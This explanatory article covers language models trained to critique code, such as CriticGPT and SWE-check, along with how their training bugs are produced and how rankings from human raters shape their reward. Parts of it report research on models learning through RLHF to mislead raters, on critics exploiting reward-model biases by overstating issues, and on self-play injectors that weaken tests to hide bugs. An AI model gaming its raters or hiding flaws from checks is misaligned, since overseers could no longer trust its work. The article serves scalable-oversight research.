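# Language models trained to write critiques that find bugs in code

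## What a trained code critic is and why one is built

A code critic is a language model trained specifically to read code and write comments on what is wrong with it. The best-documented example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 and described in June 2024. OpenAI built it to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI uses those ratings to train ChatGPT. Later systems, including OpenAI's Codex reviewer and Cognition's SWE-check, extend the idea from short snippets to whole repositories.

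A critic takes a request for code (the question) and the code written in response (the answer). It writes a plain-text critique in which each comment follows a quoted piece of the answer, so the reader knows which lines the comment is about. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) worked mostly with short Python answers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper on CriticGPT. CriticGPT had no access to other files or a repository.

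### The "/safedir" example

OpenAI's showcase example starts from a user study. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people a set of security-related programming tasks, 33 of them with an AI assistant at hand. One task was a Python function that takes a file path and returns the opened file, but refuses anything outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution first converts the path to absolute form with `abspath()`, which collapses any `..` steps, and then applies this check:

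```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
```

`startswith()` compares characters without regard for where a directory name ends. The path `/safedir2/keys.txt` begins with `/safedir`, so the check accepts a file from a different directory.

| Path the user supplies | After `abspath()` | Passes the check? | Really inside `/safedir`? |
|---|---|---|---|
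| `/safedir/notes.txt` | `/safedir/notes.txt` | yes | yes |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | no | no |
| `/safedir2/keys.txt` | `/safedir2/keys.txt` | yes | no |
| `/safedir/link`, a symbolic link to `/etc/passwd` | `/safedir/link` | yes | no |

The second row shows the attack most programmers think of. The code blocks it, which is partly why the function looks fine. CriticGPT quoted the `if` line and called the check insecure: "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." It recommended `os.path.commonpath()` or a more robust method.

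That advice is good but incomplete. `commonpath()` compares whole path components, so the common part of `/safedir2/keys.txt` and `/safedir` is `/`, and the check now rejects the sibling directory. The Python documentation's *os.path* page warns that `commonprefix()`, which compares paths character by character, is not secure for this purpose. The symbolic link in the last row still gets through, because `abspath()` doesn't resolve links. Blocking it requires `realpath()`, which does. The corrected code in OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal*, a guideline for developers of the open-source cloud platform, uses both `commonpath()` and `realpath()`.

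The announcement, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), shows only this one comment. The full critique, printed in the paper's appendix, also includes a complaint that the function opens files only for reading, a warning that a printed error message might leak sensitive details, and a closing demand that the programmer fix everything. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these other issues. A contractor who receives such a critique still has to work out which comment matters.

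This bug still occurs in real software. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-46338* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, recorded it in PyMdown Extensions, an add-on package for a Python text-formatting library. A prefix check meant to restrict reads to `docs` also allowed reads from `docs_internal`.

### Why OpenAI wanted one

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-4 into a usable assistant. In RLHF, people compare and rate several responses to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the assistant is then trained to produce responses with high predicted ratings. This process checks whether code works only to the extent that the raters do. If a rater reads the `/safedir` function, sees a sensible-looking security check and gives it the top rating, training will favour more code like it.

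OpenAI said it built CriticGPT because, as ChatGPT improves, its remaining mistakes become more subtle and harder to spot for the people who compare its answers. OpenAI called this a fundamental limitation of RLHF. McAleese and colleagues also worry that training that optimises hard against a systematic blind spot in human judgement could produce dangerous behaviour.

It is less clear how much this happens in practice than why it could. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students with Python experience to judge programs that a model wrote before and after such training. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The share of wrong programs they accepted as correct rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, while the programs barely improved. As a stand-in for human ratings, the training rewarded a program for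 passing the two easiest tests for its problem.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* has since challenged this result. The training code cut off the ends of about a third of the programming problems and capped the model's programs at 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The cap alone may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics reran only one of the paper's question-answering setups, where the effect vanished after their fixes, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the programming figures. They do not dispute the incentive to mislead, so it seems fair to accept that mechanism but put little weight on the 18 points.

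Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. A critic is about the simplest such method, and it rests on the assumption that checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw. The assumption holds in the `/safedir` case, where few raters would think of a sibling directory, but anyone who has read the comment can create `/safedir2` and try it. It holds less well when the critic makes an obscure claim about an unfamiliar library, which the rater may be unable to confirm or reject.

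### The 2022 predecessor

OpenAI had already trained a model to critique prose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked on topic-based summarisation, where a model summarises one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage is a story about a king named Steve, and the request is to summarise the setting. The summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. The model learned to write such critiques through supervised fine-tuning on critiques written by people, and the same model also learned to write the summaries.

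To see whether the critiques helped, the team asked people to list every flaw in a summary. Some summaries came from the model, some from people who wrote them in good faith, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Half of the evaluators also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. On model-written summaries, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% without help, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

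Finding more flaws isn't necessarily an improvement, since people who see eight complaints may accept some bad ones. The deliberately misleading summaries made it possible to check this, because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged the evaluators' other criticisms, and considered 71% valid when evaluators had help and 73% when they didn't. So the extra criticisms were about as sound as the ordinary ones. That is decent evidence for the basic idea, though the largest increase was in minor flaws, and the model's critiques were still substantially less helpful than those written by people.

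McAleese and colleagues name this work as the closest predecessor of CriticGPT and list what they changed. They used larger models and moved from a research dataset of summaries to real requests from ChatGPT's training data. They also replaced imitation of human-written critiques with RLHF, which trains the model on reviewers' ratings. The model therefore learns to write critiques that reviewers prefer once they see them, which may include comments that none of the reviewers would have come up with.

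### How a critic differs from other ways of finding bugs

A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A failing test is hard evidence, unlike a critic's comment, but somebody has to think of the right input first, and even then the test can miss the bug. OpenStack's guideline on preventing this sort of attack once contained the `startswith()` mistake in its own sample code. Kaiser's bug report, *Docs*, showed the sample function accepting a file under `/home/admin` when the permitted directory was `/home/ad`. A second developer copied the code, ran the same call, got the safe answer and suggested a paste error. The call used a relative path, so the result depended on the folder he ran it from.

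A static analyser searches source code for patterns defined by hand-written rules, without running the code. CodeQL's rule *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote* covers the Java version of the `/safedir` bug by flagging a prefix check on a directory path that lacks a closing slash. For a known pattern, such a rule is probably a better choice than a language model. But it covers only that pattern, and the analyser has no access to the user's request, so it cannot detect clean code that does something other than what the user asked for. A critic reads the request along with the code and does not need a separate rule for each kind of mistake.

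Classifiers output only a verdict on whether code is buggy. Being able to give the right verdict doesn't guarantee being able to write a good critique, or vice versa. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to do both and found signs that the models could recognise a poor summary without being able to articulate what was wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues found the reverse. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code, then took the tenth of cases on which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in around 54% of them. A verdict alone would also be of limited use to a human rater, who would still have to find the bug.

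A trained code critic is most similar to a general model prompted to review code. McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT as such a baseline, giving it the same prompt as CriticGPT. Both systems started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), so the difference between them comes from their subsequent training, and ChatGPT was trained with more computing power. Contractors nonetheless preferred CriticGPT's critiques in about 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs.

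### How to score a critique

Suppose a user asks for a function that averages a list of prices, leaves out refunds (which appear as negative numbers) and returns 0 for an empty list. The answer is this invented code:

```python
def average_price(prices):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
        if prices[i] >= 0:
            total += prices[i]
        count += 1
    return total / count
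```

It has three real faults. Python counts list positions from 0, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the first price. The counter includes refunds, which drags the average down. And an empty list makes the function divide by zero and crash. Say that a contractor planted the first fault on purpose, and that a critic returns four comments:

| Quoted code | Comment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `range(1, len(prices))` | The loop skips the first price. | real, and the planted bug |
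| `count += 1` | This counts refunds too. | real |
| `total = 0` | `price_sum` would be a clearer name. | nitpick |
| `prices[i]` | The index runs past the end of the list. | hallucinated bug |

A nitpick is a complaint that is true but too minor to be useful. A hallucinated bug is a reported problem that does not exist. In this example, the loop correctly stops at the last price.

Recall is the share of real problems that the critique reports, which is two out of three here. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. It is three out of four if the nitpick, a true but trivial complaint, counts as real, and two out of four if it doesn't. McAleese and colleagues use the word loosely enough to allow both readings. In one place, a precise critic is one whose claims are likely to be true, and in another, precision means avoiding hallucinations or nitpicks.

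In practice, they rate whole critiques on a scale from 1 to 7. Comprehensiveness is whether the critique covers every clear and severe problem. This one fails because it never mentions the crash on an empty list. Critique-bug inclusion, or CBI, is whether the critique mentions one bug specified beforehand. If that bug is the skipped first price, the critique gets the highest score, but if it is the crash, the critique gets the lowest. They also answer separate yes-or-no questions about whether the critique has at least one nitpick and at least one hallucinated bug. This critique has both, and the answers would be the same if it had five hallucinated bugs.

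Some of these questions are harder for a rater than others. To judge comprehensiveness, a contractor must know about faults that the critique may not mention, and people struggle to find such faults. To judge critique-bug inclusion, the contractor only compares the critique with a written description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed with each other considerably more on this question than on the rest. But somebody must know the bug before the rating starts, so OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT.

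## Where the buggy code for training comes from

Most of the code that CriticGPT trained on contained bugs that people had been paid to insert, a process OpenAI called tampering. Almost all of the starting material was real ChatGPT requests and answers in which at least half the lines of the answer were Python. The researchers kept only the largest block of code from each answer. The answers averaged roughly 300 to 400 tokens.

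### Tampering, step by step

Take the price-averaging task again, this time with a correct (and again invented) answer:

```python
def average_price(prices):
    kept = [p for p in prices if p >= 0]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept) if kept else 0
```

The contractor starts by adding a subtle bug to the code. For example, they might change `p >= 0` to `p > 0`. The function would then exclude free items as well as refunds, so the average of `[0, 10]` would be 10 instead of 5. It would still run without crashing and give the right result for most inputs.

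Next, the contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. For example, they might write, "This drops items priced at 0, although only negative numbers are refunds." Raters later compare critiques with this description.

The contractor also runs a critic on the tampered code three times. The critiques vary from run to run, and the bug qualifies if at least one of them misses it. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, which is lenient anyway. If the critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the bug qualifies with probability 1 − *p*³. That probability is 87.5% for a bug the critic catches half the time and 49% for one it catches 80% of the time.

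That leniency may well be useful. The same contractor then ranks several model-written critiques of the tampered code, and the ranking is most informative when only some of them mention the bug. If the critic could never find the bug, the contractor would have to rank its critiques on other grounds.

McAleese and colleagues report that the check, even when loosely enforced, made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the critics and the research team to find. Twice during data collection, they updated the critic that contractors used for the check. Much of the training data therefore consists of bugs that ChatGPT missed, and much consists of bugs that an early CriticGPT missed. The team used classifiers for planted bugs partly to confirm that the edits left no trivially detectable trace.

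### Why not train on unmodified answers?

It would be simpler to have contractors rank critiques of ChatGPT's answers as they stand. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for not relying on this:

- Style influences which critique people prefer, so a high preference rate may overstate how good a critic is.
- Contractors may be unable to check a critique that makes obscure claims.
- Contractors may not notice an important problem that a critique missed.
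- Many answers have no severe problem, so they are less useful for teaching a critic to find one.

If contractors struggle to check claims and notice omissions, they should often disagree about which critique is better. The researchers measured how often two contractors who judged the same pair of critiques preferred the same one. Agreement was low on poorly rated answers from real ChatGPT data and significantly higher on tampered code, where contractors could read a description of the bug. But the tampered code also contained different and generally more severe bugs, which may explain some of the extra agreement.

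In a more direct test, the researchers trained versions of CriticGPT only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. At their compute budget, these critics did far worse on both inserted and detected bugs than critics trained mostly on inserted bugs. Detected bugs are mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself and that a rater had already caught. The poor result on inserted bugs is unsurprising, since these critics had never trained on one. The result on detected bugs is more surprising, because those bugs come from unmodified ChatGPT answers, the kind of code these critics had trained on. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among the raters led to a worse reward model.

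The result would be stronger if the researchers had given the size of the gap. GPT-4 did the grading in place of people. The researchers also limit the claim to their own compute budget, so a much larger set of unmodified answers might have made up for the noisier ratings. No experiment isolates the effect of style or of answers without severe problems. Still, the result on detected bugs is fairly good evidence that a known bug is useful for training even if it is artificial. The final training set was mostly tampered code, with some unmodified answers mixed in.

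### How inserted bugs differ from detected ones

| | Inserted bugs | Detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | a contractor's deliberate edit | a mistake ChatGPT made by itself |
| Source of the description | the contractor who inserted the bug | the rater who first caught it |
| Average severity | higher | lower |
| Difficulty for human reviewers | higher | lower |
| Main bias | unlike the errors models naturally make | only errors that a person has already caught |

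OpenAI measured difficulty by how often raters judged human-written critiques comprehensive, which happened more often for detected bugs. However, a bug entered the detected set only if a rater had given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. Neither set contains the natural mistakes that raters overlooked, so the result doesn't show that natural bugs are easy.

A later benchmark, from *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much the selection matters. It kept the programming tasks and tests the same and varied only the source of the buggy code. For one version, annotators made one to four small edits to a correct human-written solution, which is close to tampering. For two others, a language model tried to solve the task, and the researchers kept a program that ran but failed at least one test, whether or not a person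 would have noticed the error. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, working without test results, repaired 67.7% of the human-inserted bugs but only 19.7% of the errors from a small Qwen model and 17.3% of those from the stronger gpt-oss-20b.

Repairing a bug is a different task from finding it. Inserted bugs are easier to repair partly because they leave most of a correct solution in place, while a failed attempt may need a complete rewrite, and GPT-5.2 could solve only 46.5% of these tasks from scratch. But the bugs also differ in kind. The Qwen model's errors tended to be wrong types and misused libraries, while those of gpt-oss-20b tended to be missed edge cases and violated constraints. Training a critic on human edits gives it a skewed sample of the mistakes models make.

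CriticGPT developed such a skew. The version that relied on reinforcement learning alone had a greater advantage over ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected ones. McAleese and colleagues conclude that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs, though they do not list the types. This probably happened because, in most training examples, the rater knew about a particular inserted bug and could easily reward a critique for mentioning it, while a comment on another kind of flaw earned less reward and might look like a nitpick. The team also used success on inserted bugs as its main measure for most of the project, which would have favoured models with the same habit. Longer critiques, selected with the help of the reward model, generally improved results on both sets.

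### Bugs mined from project history

The histories of software projects contain natural bugs that the people who wrote them missed. Version-control systems such as Git store a project's history as a series of commits, each a saved set of changes. When a commit fixes a bug, researchers can often trace the bug back to the commit that caused it. A critic can then train on the code as it stood just after that earlier commit, with the fix as the reference answer.

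McAleese and colleagues preferred tampering to an existing collection of bugs because it kept the code similar to what language models write. That objection matters less for a critic that reviews changes to whole repositories, since project history is full of such changes. Cognition, whose products include the Windsurf code editor, trained SWE-check on bugs that later fixes had exposed. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, show one from the open-source repository block/goose. The following code is a simplified reconstruction from their description:

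```rust
for name in self.extensions.lock().await.keys() {
    self.read_resource_from_extension(name).await;
}
```

A lock protects the list of extensions so that only one part of the program can use it at a time. The loop holds this lock until it has processed every extension. For each one, it calls `read_resource_from_extension`, which may try to take the same lock. If it does, the function waits for the loop to release the lock while the loop waits for the function to finish. This deadlock made the extension manager hang when it tried to read resources.

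The fix, in pull request #5066, copies the names while holding the lock, releases it, and then loops over the copy:

```rust
let names: Vec<String> =
    self.extensions.lock().await.keys().cloned().collect();
for name in &names {
    self.read_resource_from_extension(name).await;
}
```

Cognition traced the bug to commit `cd0b7d69`. During training, SWE-check starts from the repository at that commit and has to report the bugs it finds, which the training system compares with the known ones. To find this bug, the critic has to read the loop and also know what the called function does with the lock. This real bug is a more demanding example than most short snippets could provide.

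Feng and colleagues do not say how they traced each fix to the commit that introduced the bug. The standard approach is a family of algorithms called SZZ, which dates from 2005. It takes the lines that a fix deleted or changed and uses `git blame` to find the commit that last edited each one before the fix. In the goose example, it would find the last commit to edit the line with the lock, which is the right one unless someone has since reformatted or reorganised the code.

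The method has a bigger problem with fixes that only add lines, because there is no old line to trace. A forgotten check for an empty list is a typical case. It also fails when the fix and the original mistake are in different files. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSZZ*, cite figures of 17.47% and 7.20% for these two cases among bug fixes in the Linux kernel, so tracing by `git blame` cannot work for nearly a quarter of them. Even the best earlier method, which used a language model to assess the candidates, found only 55.2% of the responsible commits. Their own system lets a language model search the project history for up to 15 turns and improves on that method's F1 score by up to 27.2%. (F1 combines precision and recall into a single number.)

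If a tracing method finds no commit, the critic loses a training example, and if it finds the wrong one, the critic learns to report a bug in code that doesn't contain it. Developers may also have missed some of the bugs in a commit, so a critic may report a real bug that is missing from the answer key. Data collected using `git blame` would also contain few bugs caused by missing code. Given what happened with CriticGPT, a critic trained on it might learn to overlook such bugs.

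SWE-check's results suggest that the data source matters here too. On bugs held out from the same pipeline as the training data, training closed a 0.09 gap in F1 between SWE-check's starting model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On bugs Cognition collected in its own codebase, it only narrowed the gap, from 0.49 to 0.29. Feng and colleagues expect further work on the data pipeline to reduce the remaining gap.

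### Bugs that models insert

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI suggested training models to do the tampering in future work. They thought this might produce subtly wrong code that was closer to a model's usual output, and it would also reduce the need for contractors. Since late 2025, several groups have trained models to insert bugs through self-play, in which a model creates problems that it, or another copy of it, learns to solve.

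In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a single 32-billion-parameter model two roles. As the injector, it explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, breaks the code, and then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. As the solver, it gets the broken repository and the missing test requirements, and must make all the tests pass. Automatic checks accept a bug only if it makes some tests fail and every changed file contributes to the failure.

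The injector's reward depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

| Outcome | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| The bug fails the automatic checks | −1 |
| Every repair attempt succeeds, or none does | −0.8 |
| Some repair attempts succeed | 1 − 1.8*s* |

The reward is 0.775 if one attempt in eight succeeds and 0.1 if half succeed. Like OpenAI's three-sample check, it is meant to collect bugs that are hard for the current model, but unlike that check, it also penalises bugs that are too hard to solve.

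The instructions mattered more than the solve-rate part of the reward, which brought almost no benefit over simply rewarding bugs that passed the checks. When the researchers just asked the model to introduce bugs, it collapsed into superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, which gave the solver little to learn from. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. The best results came from mixing these removals with bugs made by undoing past changes from the project's history.

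With the best recipe, the model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software issues. It also stayed ahead of a version trained on issues and tests prepared by people. The differences between the injection methods were much smaller, and even training on the one-line bugs improved the model somewhat.

The same ranking may not hold for critics. A one-line change is easy to repair when a failing test points to it, but it may be hard to spot for a critic that only reads the code. Removing a large piece of code gives a solver a lot to rebuild, but a critic might notice immediately that the code is missing. Undoing an old bug fix seems the most promising of these methods for critique, because it restores a mistake that someone actually made.

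Harder bugs are not necessarily more realistic. Choi and colleagues let a 7-billion-parameter model make any edit to short Python programs, as long as the result still ran and failed a test. Its bugs became harder over time, and the model got better at repairing them. On realistic bugs, however, its repair rate rose at first and then fell, and it fell most on bugs that people had written or edited. An edit can make a program fail a test without being a mistake that anyone would plausibly make.

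The remedy was a reference set of 900 realistic bugs. The injector earned extra reward for edits that resembled these bugs, and the solver practised on some of them directly. The average repair rate was 25.8% before training, 29.1% after ordinary self-play and 36.1% with both measures. With only one, it was 29.5% or 30.9%, depending on the measure. Even 50 reference bugs helped. If this carries over to critique, OpenAI's detected bugs could help train a model to tamper with code, even if there are too few of them to train a critic on their own.

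Wei and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play should stay close to real code. An injector could hide one type of bug under more and more confusing code, which would keep the difficulty at the ideal level while the solver learned nothing new. They recommend using a wide range of real repositories and stopping self-play before the injector settles into such a strategy.

Many generated bugs also provide no training signal for the solver. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 bugs that a model had injected into repositories, with four repair attempts for each. All four attempts failed on 47 of the bugs and all four succeeded on 3. The training method learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so these 50 bugs, or 79.4%, provided no signal. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 unsolved bugs at least once, and its solutions could serve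 as demonstrations.

With this help, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. The researchers' own implementation of Wei and colleagues' method, which uses self-play without a teacher, reached 29.1%. That gain is much smaller than the original 7.8 points, though this run used a different model and started from just 101 issues.

All three systems train models to repair code, and none trains a critic. The solver earns its reward when the tests pass, so it never has to explain the bug to a person. Wei and colleagues left out written bug descriptions because free-form text is hard to grade automatically. They also doubt that self-play could improve a model's use of human language without continued exposure to text written by people.

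To produce training data for a critic, the injector would have to describe each bug the way OpenAI's contractors did, and somebody would have to check the descriptions. This seems feasible for deliberate edits, because the injector's changes show what it broke. Wei and colleagues also turned the solver's failed repairs into new problems, and describing those bugs would be harder. They are probably closer to the mistakes models naturally make, but nobody planned them, so they come without an explanation of what went wrong.

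## Training on human rankings of critiques

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with the same RLHF process as ChatGPT, except that contractors ranked several critiques of each piece of code instead of ordinary answers. After training, a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) can use the reward model trained on these rankings to choose among CriticGPT's critiques.

CriticGPT's reward was therefore an estimate of how much a contractor would like the critique, not a direct measure of whether it found a bug. So what CriticGPT learned depended heavily on what the contractors saw and how they judged the critiques.

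### The comparison task

On tampered code, the contractor who had just inserted the bug compared four critiques at once. Models had written three of them. The fourth, which McAleese and colleagues call the gold critique, came from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on these questions:

| Question | A score of 1 | A score of 7 |
|---|---|---|
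| Does it point out the bug described above? | definitely missed | definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | missing problems | all problems mentioned |
| Does it have at least one nitpick? | no | yes |
| Does it have at least one fake problem (a hallucinated bug)? | no | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? | the worst critique | the best critique |

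On every question except the last, a 4 means "I'm unsure", so a 5 for nitpicks means the contractor leans towards thinking there is one. A contractor who had inserted several bugs answered the first question separately for each bug. Contractors also had to explain their ratings in writing, and a more experienced colleague reviewed a random selection of tasks (14% for the median contractor).

Consider the price-averaging function again, with `p >= 0` changed to `p > 0` so that it drops free items. It still correctly returns 0 for an empty list. A contractor might score four critiques as follows (both the critiques and the scores are invented):

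| Critique | Mentions the inserted bug | Has a fake problem | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold: "This drops items priced at 0, although only negative numbers are refunds." | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| A: "Free items are missing from the average. The function also crashes on an empty list." | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| B: "`kept` is a vague name." | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C: "The function crashes on an empty list." | 1 | 7 | 1 |

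Contractors had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. These aims conflict in critique A, which finds the bug but also makes a false claim, so another contractor could reasonably have ranked the harmless critique B above it.

The reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking. A's 7 for mentioning the bug affects training only if it leads the contractor to rank A higher. The researchers used the contractors' other answers to evaluate critics. They compared these scores within each task, because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across many. For example, a critique that scores 2 for comprehensiveness ranks above one that scores 1 on the same task, even though both leave out something serious.

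### From rankings to a trained critic

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to train one, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If *d* is critique A's score minus critique B's, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is `1 / (1 + exp(-d))`. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made. A ranking of four critiques contains six such choices, one for each pair.

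The next stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring critiques more likely. PPO limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, and RLHF usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) explains.

During this stage, CriticGPT trained only on requests for critiques, all taken from the reward model's dataset. Like CriticGPT, the reward model started from the same checkpoint as its ChatGPT counterpart. The researchers trained it on all the critique comparisons and as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the compute budget allowed, and tuned this mix for the best results on held-out critique data.

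They collected the comparisons over several months, from many versions and sizes of model, and merged them into one training set. The texts in it were short. These are their lengths in tokens:

| | Unmodified code: mean | Unmodified code: 95th percentile | Tampered code: mean | Tampered code: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 92 | 334 | 110 | 405 |
| Answer | 313 | 547 | 396 | 660 |
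| Model critique | 226 | 524 | 310 | 704 |
| Human critique | none | none | 126 | 284 |

McAleese and colleagues also give the total number of tokens in each category. Dividing the totals by the means suggests a fairly small dataset, with roughly 7,300 tampered answers, each with three model critiques and one human critique, and 5,700 unmodified answers, each with four model critiques. By this estimate, only about 56% of the answers were tampered with, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the large majority of the training data came from tampering. They may have counted or weighted the data differently.

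### Where raters agreed

McAleese and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement was highest for the reference bug, which was described to contractors in advance, and significantly lower for comprehensiveness, nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

Disagreement about hallucinated bugs is more worrying than disagreement about nitpicks, because whether a bug exists is mostly a factual question, while people draw the line between minor and trivial problems in different places. These measurements come from code with inserted bugs, so contractors had a reference description of the inserted bug and still disagreed about the rest of the critique.

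Contractors showed low agreement about which of two critiques was better overall when the answers were unmodified, but this measurement probably slightly understates their true agreement. The researchers broke ties at random, so two contractors who both considered a pair equally good would count as disagreeing half the time.

Disagreement among contractors weakens the reward. If 95% of them prefer critiques that catch a certain bug to critiques that miss it, the best-fitting scores under the Bradley–Terry model are 2.9 points apart. If only 60% do, the gap is 0.4 points, and the critic gains little reward from catching the bug. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) lists CriticGPT among the methods limited by the high cost and uncertain quality of human annotation. The agreement results support the concern about quality, at least for judgements other than whether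 a critique caught the known bug.

### What the reward can teach wrongly

A reward model learns the raters' weaknesses along with their good judgement. Wen and colleagues list some of these weaknesses, including a tendency to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Style and obscure claims can also mislead people who rate critiques, and both were among OpenAI's reasons for using tampered code. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors overrated their own critiques.

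Length is the best-documented stylistic influence on human ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed people's ratings of general AI answers, controlling for the prompt, the model and the answer's position. Ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. Some of this preference for length may be justified, since longer answers can contain more useful material. But RLHF can greatly amplify even a slight skew towards length in the preference data, according to research summarised in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

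CriticGPT's training may have favored shorter critiques. Contractors scored critiques for conciseness, and the gold critiques were less than half as long as the model critiques they were ranked against. If contractors usually put the gold critique near the top, the reward model would have been trained on thousands of examples in which the shorter critique ranked higher. CriticGPT did become more concise than ChatGPT, and the gold critiques seem a plausible contributor, though McAleese and colleagues did not test this. Because the gold critiques cover only the inserted bugs, they may also have added to CriticGPT's tendency to leave out other kinds of error.

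A reward model may also prefer assertive language even when the confidence doesn't reflect correctness, which *BiasReducer* (2026) calls confidence bias. A critic could exploit this bias by describing small issues as serious. CriticGPT overstated some issues in its published samples, though it's impossible to tell from them whether the reward caused this.

When only one of two critiques catches the reference bug, the contractor has a good reason to prefer that critique, so style has less influence on the ranking. The reference bug doesn't help when both critiques catch it or both miss it. If each critique independently catches the bug with probability *p*, exactly one of two catches it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. By this estimate, contractors must decide at least half of the pairs of model critiques on other grounds.

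Obscure claims are harder to deal with. In one published sample, CriticGPT reviewed encryption code written by a participant in the security study that the `/safedir` task came from. The code imports the Python library pycryptodome under the name `Crypto`. CriticGPT objected that the library's preferred name is `Cryptodome`, and that using `Crypto` risks a clash with the outdated library pycrypto. It also warned that the code discards the authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect tampering with the encrypted message.

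McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this code describes a hallucinated bug, but they don't identify which. The warning about the tag is sound. The comment about the name is only partly right. The two libraries can clash, but pycryptodome installs as `Crypto`, while `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate edition called pycryptodomex. Few contractors would know this, and even those with years of Python experience might not.

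If someone had inserted a bug into this code, the contractor could have used the bug's description to determine whether CriticGPT found it. The description would not have given any information about the library's name or revealed any other serious problem that the critique missed. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a model's hallucinations.

Using a reference bug has the side effect of inflating self-ratings, because the gold critique is the contractor's own work. Contractors were not told where each critique came from, but they could presumably recognise a description they had just written. They typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive. For evaluation, the researchers made sure that no contractor rated their own critique. During training,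 an inflated score distorts only the three pairs that include the gold critique. It doesn't change the order of the three model critiques, which is probably more relevant to PPO because PPO depends on distinguishing between critiques that a model might write.

Another option is to use the human critique as a reference answer, so that training doesn't depend on how people rank their own critiques against a model's. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the researchers trained models that write a critique before judging which of two answers is better. They rewarded correct final judgements and overlap between the core arguments of the model's critique and those of a human one. For both models tested, this worked consistently better than rewarding the judgement alone. The method still depends on the human critique being correct and reasonably complete.

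Despite these problems, CriticGPT's reward model seems to have learned something about the quality of critiques. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When they prioritised answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores, reviewers were more likely to find a problem, and the critiques contained fewer hallucinations. A reward model that had learned only to score a certain style highly probably wouldn't have produced these results.

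### Separating the critique data from compute

The production version of ChatGPT had significantly more training data and compute than CriticGPT, which complicates comparison between them. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on detected bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to CriticGPT making fewer but more reliable claims, and partly to it having less compute.

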